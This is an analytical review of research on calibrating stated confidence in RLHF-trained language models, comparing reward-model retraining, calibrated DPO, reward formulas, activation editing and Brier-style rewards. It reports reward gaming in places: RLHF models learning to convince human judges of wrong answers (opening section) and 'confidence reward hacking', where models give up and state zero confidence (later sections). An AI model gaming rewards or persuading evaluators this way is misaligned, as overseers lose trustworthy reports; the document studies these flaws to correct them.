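Evidence on people is much thinner than evidence on models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) addresses the closest question, whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. The researchers used RLHF to train a language model on two tasks where a program can check the answer, questions about long texts (from the QuALITY dataset) and programming problems (from APPS). They then hired people with relevant expertise to judge the model's outputs from before and after training.

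They mainly measured how often the output was correct, how often people accepted it as correct, and how often people misjudged it. They also measured the false positive rate, which is how often people accepted a wrong output. They calculated this rate using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in accuracy couldn't distort the comparison. They report that RLHF made the model better at convincing people on both tasks, beyond any improvement in its answers.

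None of these measures involves stated confidence. A model can persuade people with a well-chosen quotation, a tidy program or a longer argument, and any of these might explain the result. The study supports the broader claim that a policy trained on human approval can learn to win approval without being right, but it doesn't show that this happens through a preference for confident wording.

The reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to confidence, although it involved no training. People relied on answers with plain openings 86.3% of the time and on answers with openings that expressed doubt 9.5% of the time. As a rough illustration, if a model got 30 out of 100 questions wrong and hedged on half of those, people would rely on about 14 of the 30 wrong answers at these rates. If training removed the hedges and changed nothing else, they would rely on about 26.

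The real effect could be much smaller, since the participants had no answer to judge for themselves. People may also react less strongly to a line reading "Confidence: 10" than to a sentence beginning "I'm not sure", especially once they notice that the number never changes.

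## Retraining the reward model on high-confidence and low-confidence versions

If the reward model's preference for high numbers pushes a policy towards "Confidence: 10", the most direct remedy is to remove that preference before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues try this with PPO-M (PPO with calibrated reward modeling). They fine-tune an existing reward model on preference pairs with confidence lines attached, then run PPO against it. They keep the prompts and PPO settings from PPO†, which also used prompts requesting confidence scores but kept the original reward model, so comparing the two shows the effect of the new reward model.

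### The calibration dataset

The pairs come from twelve public preference datasets covering chat, code, maths and safety. Leng and colleagues drop multi-turn conversations, because a single confidence score makes little sense for them, and texts longer than 8,192 tokens, which they would have to cut short.

They then filter by preference strength, the gap between the quality scores a dataset gives its chosen and rejected responses. The minimum gap is between 1 and 3.5 for most datasets, and 50 for one whose scores evidently use a larger scale. They set each dataset's minimum so that about 2,500 pairs remain, roughly 30,000 in all. The filter is meant to exclude pairs such as two correct solutions to the same maths problem, where the rejected response doesn't deserve a low number.

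Four of the twelve datasets have no quality scores, so Leng and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from each at random, which means about a third of the data is not filtered by quality. In the other datasets, the filter also removes pairs of similar quality, and a reward model trained mainly on obvious differences may be less help with the subtle errors a policy makes.

Each remaining pair becomes four texts, a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response, made with the same instruction and number ranges as in the RewardBench test. The method needs no verified answers, so it also works for open-ended requests. However, the reward model learns to match confidence to what annotators preferred, which isn't always correct.

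### The calibrated loss on one pair

Write x̂ for the question with the instruction, h for a high number and l for a low one. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( R(x̂, y_c, h) − R(x̂, y_c, l) ) − log σ( R(x̂, y_r, l) − R(x̂, y_r, h) ).

The first term falls as a high confidence number raises the chosen response's reward, and the second falls as a low one raises the rejected response's reward. Suppose a biased reward model adds 0.5 to the reward of either answer about James's sprints when it states a high number, and fine-tuning reverses this effect for the wrong answer only.

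| Text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "540 metres. Confidence: 9" | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "540 metres. Confidence: 2" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "180 metres. Confidence: 9" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "180 metres. Confidence: 2" | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the gap is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong answer, so the loss is 0.474 + 0.974 = 1.448. Afterwards both gaps are 0.5 and the loss is 0.948. At the start, the gradient on each of the wrong answer's scores has magnitude 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the right answer's, so training mainly reduces the bias.

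A reward model that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones has to give both the same bonus b for high confidence. Because the data contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, its loss is −log σ(b) − log σ(−b). This is lowest at b = 0, so such a model does best by ignoring the confidence line.

More generally, if the reward model can only give a response a probability p of being the chosen one, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap between its high and low copies equals p. The gap is then log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 at p = 0.9, zero at 0.5 and −0.85 at 0.3. The bonus for high confidence therefore grows with the reward model's certainty, but PPO exaggerates it. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the high number by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.01, the starting value for Llama3-8B, this factor is already about 55 at p = 0.51. The best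 policy would therefore write a high number whenever p is above one half and a low one whenever it is below, with little in between. Real runs stop well short of that, but the method is not designed to produce a rating of 7 for answers that are right 70% of the time.

### What the loss leaves out

The ideal order from the two-by-two test puts the chosen response with low confidence above the rejected response with low confidence. The calibrated loss has no term for this, because it compares each response only with its own copy. Adding 3 to both of the wrong answer's scores in the last column gives 3.5 with "Confidence: 9" and 4.0 with "Confidence: 2". The loss is still 0.948, but "180 metres. Confidence: 2" scores 1.5 points higher than "540 metres. Confidence: 9". A policy could therefore get more reward for a wrong answer with low confidence than for a correct answer with high confidence.

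Starting with a reward model that already ranks answers protects against this, as does keeping the fine-tuning short. The Llama3-8B reward model gets one pass over the data and the Mistral-7B one gets two. At 256 pairs per update, a pass is about 120 updates.

Leng and colleagues also tried adding the ordinary preference loss to the calibrated one. During fine-tuning, the reward model separated chosen from rejected responses about as well with the calibrated loss alone as with both. They conclude that the extra term doesn't improve calibration, but in their comparison, the row for the calibrated loss alone mistakenly repeats the exact figures they report elsewhere for a variant of PPO-C, a different method. The combined loss should be compared with the paper's main PPO-M results.

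Adding the ordinary loss to PPO-M makes the results worse in that comparison. With direct answers from Llama3-8B, average ECE over the six test sets rises from 0.375 to 0.453, and average AUC falls from 0.556 to 0.517. The MT-Bench score falls from 8.05 to 7.75. Accuracy plus ECE, the upper limit on average stated confidence, is 0.988, compared with 0.919 for PPO-M and 0.997 for PPO†, so the policy had gone back to writing "10" almost everywhere. Leng and colleagues don't explain why. The ordinary loss may have interfered with the calibration, or the difference may be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

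### Preferences after calibration

The table shows how the Llama3-8B reward model behaved on RewardBench before and after fine-tuning.

| Mode | Sides compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER_ONLY | chosen : rejected | 2,460 : 514 | 2,442 : 535 |
| CONFIDENCE_REVERSED | chosen, low score : rejected, high score | 1,440 : 1,542 | 2,060 : 923 |
| CHOSEN_WITH_CONF | high score : low score | 2,908 : 76 | 1,915 : 1,069 |
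| REJECTED_WITH_CONF | high score : low score | 2,785 : 177 | 1,127 : 1,855 |

After retraining, the reward model prefers the chosen response in 82% of pairs of plain answers, down from 83%, so the gap in the loss did no visible harm here. In the reversed mode, it prefers the chosen response 69% of the time, up from 48%, but still in 382 fewer pairs than without confidence lines.

Across chosen and rejected responses together, the reward model preferred the high confidence number 96% of the time before retraining and 51% after. The general bias is gone, much as expected from the loss, but the model only partly learned to match confidence to quality. It now prefers the appropriate number (high for chosen responses, low for rejected ones) on 63% of responses, up from 52%, where ignoring quality would give 50%. It got worse on chosen responses alone, and now prefers the low number on 36% of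 them.

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the test uses the same instruction, confidence line and ranges of numbers as the fine-tuning data. Leng and colleagues don't report how the calibrated models react to a confidence line without the instruction, or to doubt expressed in words. Others could check this, at least for Mistral-7B, because HINT-lab has released the calibrated reward model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a link to the calibration dataset. Charts in the paper show the same change of direction for the Mistral model as for the Llama one.

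### Accuracy and calibration error after PPO-M

The next table averages the six test sets that the report used for PPO and PPO†.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, PPO-M | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO† | ECE, PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answers | 0.541 | 0.544 | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.644 | 0.661 | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.256 |
| Mistral-7B, direct answers | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.327 |
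| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.272 |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than plain PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and test set, and a lower ECE than PPO† in all 24, while maintaining accuracy. In the paper's headline result, for Llama3-8B working step by step on GSM8K, ECE fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The introduction presents this as a gain over plain PPO, but the figures match the comparison with PPO†. Against plain PPO, ECE fell by 6.57 points and accuracy rose by 3.11 points, so nearly half of the fall in ECE comes from better answers.

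General ability didn't drop much either. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, PPO-M scored 8.05 with Llama3-8B, against 8.00 for plain PPO, and 7.95 with Mistral-7B, against 7.84. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, PPO-M scored slightly lower than plain PPO with both models (14.1 against 14.6, and 9.9 against 10.5).

The share of training prompts that ask for confidence matters more. When Leng and colleagues raised it from 25% of single-turn prompts to 50% and then 100%, the MT-Bench score for Llama3-8B fell from 8.05 to 7.88 and then 7.74. ECE showed no steady trend, but the 100% run had the highest average AUC, at 0.576, so there may be a trade-off between useful confidence scores and conversational ability.

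### Whether confidence became informative or merely lower

An overconfident model can easily lower its ECE. If it always writes "10", switching to "9" lowers its ECE by 0.1 on any test set where it is right less than 80% of the time. The table compares PPO-M's average ECE with the ECE of the same answers if they all ended in "Confidence: 9". The remaining columns give average AUC.

| Model and prompt | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, always "9" | AUC, SFT | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO† | AUC, PPO-M |
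|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answers | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.256 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.573 |
| Mistral-7B, direct answers | 0.327 | 0.343 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.516 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.570 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.602 |

Always stating a confidence of 9 does about as well as PPO-M on ECE, and slightly better in three of the four rows. The improvement in ECE is therefore not evidence that the policy has become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

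The clearest case is Mistral-7B on SciQ with direct answers. PPO-M reached an ECE of 0.0108, the lowest that Leng and colleagues report for it, with an AUC of 0.5090. The SFT model had a worse ECE, 0.0952, but a better AUC, 0.5877. The PPO-M model got 88.8% of the questions right, so writing "9" every time would give an ECE of 0.012. Its near-perfect calibration comes from a nearly constant rating that happens to match its accuracy on SciQ. On GSM8K, where the same model is right 10% of the time, the same nearly constant rating gives an ECE of 0.80.

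Leng and colleagues measured the probability of each possible confidence rating on TruthfulQA. The probability was concentrated on 10 after training with plain PPO and on 9 after training with PPO-M. The calibrated loss does not favor either rating, because it only compares ratings from 7 to 10 with ratings from 0 to 3. The order within the upper group therefore depends on whatever else the reward model has learned.

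AUC, which a constant rating can't raise, gives a mixed picture. Each cell below shows the AUC after SFT and then after PPO-M.

| Test set | Llama3-8B, direct | Llama3-8B, step by step | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.518 → 0.570 | 0.514 → 0.550 | 0.575 → 0.506 | 0.528 → 0.597 |
| SciQ | 0.607 → 0.612 | 0.650 → 0.664 | 0.588 → 0.509 | 0.624 → 0.658 |
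| CommonsenseQA | 0.589 → 0.557 | 0.616 → 0.579 | 0.560 → 0.530 | 0.621 → 0.612 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.551 → 0.581 | 0.575 → 0.567 | 0.576 → 0.557 | 0.607 → 0.640 |
| Object Counting | 0.521 → 0.523 | 0.510 → 0.534 | 0.499 → 0.507 | 0.507 → 0.550 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.518 → 0.493 | 0.557 → 0.542 | 0.502 → 0.489 | 0.537 → 0.553 |

AUC rose in 13 cells and fell in 11, and the counts were the same against plain PPO, so the paper's statement that PPO-M consistently achieves a higher AUC is too strong. Many of the changes are also small enough to be chance, since an AUC near 0.5 on test sets of this size has a standard error of up to about 0.03.

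The most notable gains were for Mistral-7B working step by step, where AUC rose on every set except CommonsenseQA, and for Llama3-8B on GSM8K with either prompt. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, AUC fell on five of the six sets. A model that has written out its reasoning may have more to base a rating on. PPO-M did better against PPO†, with a higher AUC in 16 of the 24 cells, and it undid most of the collapse in Llama3-8B. The calibrated reward model therefore prevents much of the damage that asking for confidence scores otherwise causes, but it adds little to what the SFT model could already express.

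### Calibrated DPO

The same idea works without PPO. A DPO model has an implicit reward r, so Leng and colleagues put r in place of R in the calibrated loss, multiply that loss by a weight w, and add it to the ordinary DPO loss. They call the result CDPO, for calibrated DPO. They set w to 1 for Llama3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-7B, start from models already trained with DPO, and make one pass over the calibration dataset.

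They keep the ordinary term because a DPO model distinguishes good answers from bad by small differences in probability, which fine-tuning could easily erase. The calibrated part doesn't act on the answer's own probability at all. Both copies contain the same answer, so its probability cancels, and what remains is

r(x̂, y, h) − r(x̂, y, l) = β log( π(h|x̂, y) / π_ref(h|x̂, y) ) − β log( π(l|x̂, y) / π_ref(l|x̂, y) ).

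This depends only on how likely the model is to write each number after the answer. PPO-M trains the confidence line indirectly, through a reward on at most a quarter of the training prompts, while CDPO trains it directly on every pair.

As a control, DPO† trains the same starting model on the same pairs with only the ordinary DPO loss, which shows how much the extra data contribute.

| Model and prompt | ECE, DPO | ECE, DPO† | ECE, CDPO | AUC, DPO | AUC, DPO† | AUC, CDPO |
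|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, direct answers | 0.395 | 0.325 | 0.264 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.329 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.657 |
| Llama3-8B, direct answers | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.329 | 0.532 | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.628 |

CDPO raised AUC over the original DPO model in all 24 comparisons, and over DPO† in 21. These results are much better evidence than PPO-M's that the confidence scores became informative. CDPO's largest gain was on GSM8K with Mistral-7B working step by step, where AUC rose from 0.525 to 0.718.

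The ECE results need the same caution as before, since a constant rating of 8 would give Mistral-7B an average ECE of 0.266 with direct answers, almost exactly CDPO's. More than half of Mistral-7B's fall in ECE also appears with DPO†, which was trained without confidence lines. For Llama3-8B, DPO† barely changed ECE, and the calibrated terms account for nearly all of the improvement. The paper reports that Mistral-7B's ECE fell by over 50% on three test sets, but on Professional Knowledge it fell by about 40%.

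On SciQ, the two measures again rank the methods differently. With direct answers, CDPO gave Mistral-7B an ECE of 0.0967, worse than DPO†'s 0.0149, but an AUC of 0.7236, far better than DPO†'s 0.5215. CDPO spreads the ratings more widely, and on easy questions many of them are probably too low. The CDPO model would still be more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

CDPO affected the two models differently. Mistral-7B's Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9, while Llama3-8B's fell from 15.9 to 14.7. Llama3-8B's step-by-step accuracy also fell, from 0.577 to 0.528 on GSM8K and from 0.648 to 0.567 on Object Counting. DPO† lost accuracy on both sets too, so part of the drop comes from the additional data. Leng and colleagues suggest that better settings or a dataset designed for DPO might reduce these losses, but they haven't tested either.

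### Penalising correct answers that lack confidence

He, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, train a reward model for science and maths reasoning that gives lower scores to wrong answers and to correct answers given with low confidence. They argue that a reward based only on correctness rewards small models for speculative answers without coherent reasoning. They report better results than several open reward models on science and maths benchmarks, both when the reward model picks the best of several sampled answers and when it provides the reward in PPO.

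For correct answers, this agrees with PPO-M, which also scores the confident copy higher. They differ on wrong answers, where PPO-M scores a confident answer lower than an unsure one. If a reward model penalised every wrong answer equally and also penalised doubt on correct ones, the policy would never lose reward by giving a high rating and would sometimes gain it. Applying that rule to stated confidence would deliberately reproduce the high-confidence bias.

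Retraining would have a different effect if confidence meant how reliably the policy can reach the answer, for example how often it does so in repeated attempts. Retraining would then penalize lucky guesses, regardless of the confidence number the policy wrote beside its answer. This meaning better fits the aim of discouraging speculation. Even so, better benchmark scores would show only that the policy answers more questions correctly, not that its stated confidence is informative.

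## Correcting the reward without retraining the reward model

Developers can also change the score the policy receives without retraining the reward model. Leng and colleagues apply a formula to each score, and Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state just before it outputs the score. If a program can check the answers, developers can skip the reward model and compute the reward from correctness and stated confidence.

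### PPO-C and its formula

PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation) removes the confidence line before the reward model scores the answer, so the number can't influence the score. A formula then brings the confidence back in:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the bare answer, s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is a weight, which is 2 in the main experiments. The running mean of scores, m, moves a tenth of the way towards the average of each new batch. High confidence raises the reward of an answer that scores above m and lowers the reward of one that scores below it. If the policy gives no number, s defaults to 0.5 and the reward stays at r̂.

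The table shows the reward for a good and a poor answer when w is 2 and m is 0.8.

| Score of the bare answer | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both rows end at 0.8. At this weight, any answer stated with zero confidence receives a reward of exactly m, so a policy that states zero confidence gains nothing by improving its answers. In general, the reward at s = 0 is r̂(1 − w/2) + wm/2, so above w = 2 a worse answer would receive a higher reward.

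For any one answer, the reward is a straight line in s with slope w(r̂ − m), so the best confidence is always 0 or 1. This is still true when the policy is unsure. Suppose it has a chance p of writing the answer that scores 1.2 and otherwise writes the one that scores 0.3. The average slope is 0.8p − 1.0(1 − p), or 1.8p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 0.56. The policy therefore does best by stating a confidence of 1 when p is 0.6 and 0 when p is 0.5. Under the quadratic grade used earlier to explain the ideal order, it would do best by stating 0.6 and 0.5.

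A separate problem is that the running mean covers all prompts, while the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose the running mean is 0.8, and the right answer to a hard question scores 0.5 while a wrong answer scores −0.5. PPO-C then rewards low confidence on both, treating the right answer like a wrong one. On an easy question where the right and wrong answers score 2.0 and 1.0, it rewards high confidence on both. Lower confidence on hard questions can be sensible, but only if low scores reflect difficulty rather than something else about the prompt, such as its topic. Comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem but would require generating more answers.

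PPO-C also removes only the confidence line, so a hedge in the answer itself, such as "I'm not entirely sure", still reaches the reward model and may lower the score.

### Results of PPO-C

The table gives averages over the six test sets from the PPO-M comparison, for direct answers.

| Model | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.334 | 0.541 | 0.536 |
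| Mistral-7B | 0.401 | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.557 | 0.551 |

PPO-C had lower ECE than plain PPO on all six test sets with both models. It did better than PPO-M on five of the six with Llama3-8B but worse on five of the six with Mistral-7B, so neither method is clearly better.

As with PPO-M, PPO-C lowers ECE mostly by lowering the confidence ratings. If the Llama3-8B model had given the same answers but always written "Confidence: 8", its average ECE would have been 0.300. For Mistral-7B, always writing "9" would have given 0.349. With PPO-C, Llama3-8B's average AUC was 0.542, almost the same as plain PPO's 0.545 but better than the 0.506 of PPO†, which prompts for confidence scores but does not correct the reward. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 but raised AUC only from 0.582 to 0.584.

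Leng and colleagues also varied the weight w with Llama3-8B.

| w | Average ECE | Average AUC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.542 | 8.03 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.532 | 7.91 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.542 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

A larger weight lowers ECE but also slightly lowers scores on the two chat benchmarks, and it doesn't make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose a weight of 2 because calibration was their main aim.

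The running mean was necessary. With m fixed at the reward model's average score on its own evaluation data, the policy went back to writing "10" for almost every answer. On GSM8K, accuracy and ECE again added up to exactly 1, and AUC was 0.5. The policy probably reverted because its scores were mostly above the fixed value, so nearly every answer counted as good.

They also tried a formula that adds w·|r̂|·(s − 0.5) for answers that score above the running mean and subtracts it for answers below. Its average ECE at w = 1 was 0.370, the same as the original formula's. It has no obvious advantage, because it treats an answer just above the mean very differently from one just below, and the size of the adjustment depends on the arbitrary zero point.

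Combining PPO-C with the retrained reward model from PPO-M didn't work. With direct answers, Llama3-8B's average ECE was 0.436, worse than with plain PPO, and its accuracy fell to 0.510. On GSM8K it got 5.4% of the questions right, about half as many as with plain PPO. PPO-M trains the reward model to score confidence lines, but PPO-C removes those lines before scoring, so the combined method keeps only the side effects of retraining, such as any shift in how the reward model scores plain answers. This probably explains part of the failure, though Leng and colleagues didn't test it.

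### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues' method works inside the reward model. At the last token of a response, the final layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation h, from which the output layer computes the score. They collect activations for pairs such as "The answer is 540" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540". They then subtract the average activation of the plain answers from that of the hedged ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a difference-of-means probe, along which hedging typically moves the activation.

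They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with h = (3, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p·h is 2.6, and at α = 1 the new activation is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along p.

In the standard design, the score is a weighted sum of the activation, v·h, so the corrected score is v·h − α(p·h)(v·p). On the pairs used to build the probe, this multiplies the average gap between hedged and plain answers by 1 − α. If a hedge lowers the score by 3 points on average without the correction, it lowers it by 1.5 at α = 0.5, has no average effect at α = 1, and raises it by 1.5 at α = 1.5. The correction is equivalent to changing the weights v once, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

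With the correction at full strength, hedging no longer changes the score on average. Ideally, though, a hedge would lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Whether the corrected model does this depends on what remains in the activation after the projection.

### Hedges and confidence labels after the correction

Fein and colleagues built the probes with 500 questions from each of GSM8K-MC, MMLU and PlausibleQA, and 1,172 from BigBench, then tested on other questions. The table shows averages over the four datasets, before and after the correction at full strength.

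| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34 → 46 | 40 → 49 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 → 60 | 28 → 60 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 → 64 | 53 → 74 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 → 70 | 52 → 75 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
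| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 → 60 | 46 → 72 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The penalty on hedges almost disappeared, as expected from the algebra. But the corrected models also score many correct answers higher when hedged. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranks correctly, it scored the plain right answer above its hedged copy 98% of the time before the correction and 65% after. On questions it ranks wrongly, the figure fell from 94% to 39%.

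The gap between 65% and 39% suggests that the model now prefers hedges more where it is unsure, as the researchers wanted. Part of the gap comes from the selection effect described earlier, which results from using the same score twice. DeBERTa, which ranks these answers at about chance, has a gap of 19 points after the correction. Skywork-Qwen-8B's gap is 20 points, so it may come entirely from this effect. AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap of 38 points is better evidence of the intended behaviour.

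The researchers built a probe for each of the low, medium and high confidence labels and removed all three directions. The next table gives the Spearman correlation at different strengths.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
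| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation more than doubled, to 0.386, the highest in the study. Both Llama-based models did much worse with the full-strength correction than with none, which suggests that the removed directions also carried information about whether the answer was right. At half strength, AllenAI-Llama-8B improved, while Skywork-Llama-8B's change of 0.003 was within the margin of error. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each reward model. Even a correlation of 0.386 corresponds to only about 15% of the variation in the preferred label.

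### Side effects on the reward model

The paper reports that the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the hedge correction. The accuracies listed for each model average 69.8% after the correction, mostly because DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. The other four changed by less than a point. The paper formally tests only whether accuracy fell by less than five points, and the drops here are well under that limit.

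Fein and colleagues also checked whether the probe works on ordinary responses, which don't begin with its exact wording. They took 257 RewardBench 2 cases in which the correction changed a reward model's preferred response, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty each response expressed from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.40 for the responses preferred before the correction and 3.29 for those preferred after it. The probe therefore picks up some natural forms of hedging, but the ratings don't show that the newly preferred responses were better.

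The correction can also change the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.22 points to 5.23, although ranking accuracy hardly changed. Dividing all rewards by four has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by four, so a developer who kept the old β would get much weaker training. A direction that accounts for so much of the gap probably also contains information about quality.

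The researchers did not train a policy in this study. They tested their length correction by having the reward model choose the best of 64 sampled answers, which is closer to training because it searches for answers with unusually high scores. They do not report this test for hedges or confidence labels.

### Rewards computed from checked answers

If a program can check the answer, the reward can depend on correctness and stated confidence alone. One candidate is the Brier score, which is the earlier quadratic grade minus 1. With confidence c between 0 and 1, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c².

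This works well for grading a forecaster who can't influence the outcome, but a language model chooses its answer. A right answer at confidence 1 and a wrong answer at confidence 0 both get a reward of 0. On a question the model can solve 30% of the time, an honest attempt at confidence 0.3 averages −0.21, while nonsense at confidence 0 gets 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme that can't be hacked has to meet three conditions:

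- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is highest at c = p.
- The reward for stating p honestly rises with p, so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right.

The second condition requires the slope of the average reward to be zero at c = p, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0. Rearranging, with c in place of p, gives f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, and the first condition requires both sides to be negative.

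The third condition is easy to check. Because the slope in c is zero at the honest value, the best average reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). It rises as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that f is at least as large as g there.

The table applies this to four schemes. The last column is the average reward for stating an honest confidence when the chance of being right is p.

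| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average reward when honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) |

Brier-1, which Tan and colleagues credit to earlier work by Damani and colleagues, adds one point for a right answer and meets all three conditions. Brier-2 doubles the calibration term and fails, because at zero confidence a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. When the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, it does better by giving up and stating zero confidence. The model can't exploit the correctness-only reward this way, but that reward also gives it no reason to state its confidence honestly.

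PPO-C fails the second condition. In the earlier example, a good answer earns 0.8 + 0.8s and a poor one earns 0.8 − s, so the average reward peaks at s = 0 or s = 1 instead of s = p.

A quiz helps explain the schemes that pass. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and a blank earns 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of c is like taking the quiz once for each threshold t between 0 and 1, answering when t is below c and leaving the rest blank. Adding up the scores over all thresholds, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the Brier-1 reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme meeting a slightly weaker version of the conditions is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from constants added to f and g.

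### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with variants of GRPO. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA-Modified. Questions in HotpotQA-Modified come with source texts, but the researchers removed two at random, so some questions are much harder than others.

| Reward | BigMath, hard (%) | DeepMath-103K, hard (%) | HotpotQA-Modified, easy (%) | HotpotQA-Modified, hard (%) |
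|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier-2 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Brier-1 | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

Accuracy collapsed everywhere with the plain Brier reward. With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on the hard ones, as expected if it was giving up more often on hard questions. Some of its final answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

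The conditions describe the model's incentives, but training doesn't always produce the behavior those incentives favor. Brier-2 left accuracy on hard BigMath questions almost unchanged, even though the model solves only a third of them and would get a higher reward by giving up. On DeepMath-103K, the same reward wiped out accuracy at every difficulty level. The researchers leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

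The Brier–log hybrid meets all three conditions but can still lower accuracy. Its reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues write that accuracy under such schemes is largely similar to accuracy when training on correctness alone. That is true of most of the schemes, but on DeepMath-103K the hybrid lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard questions and from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy ones. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1, which may have made training less stable.

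Schemes that pass the test can still penalize mistakes differently. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, Brier-1 deducts 0.04 for stating either 0.9 or 0.5. The hybrid deducts 0.13 for 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.5, so it discourages overconfidence more. The trained models generally followed this pattern. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and on BigMath both Brier-1 and the hybrid produced well-calibrated confidence. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, which often gave its answers in an invalid format.

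### Answers that nobody can check

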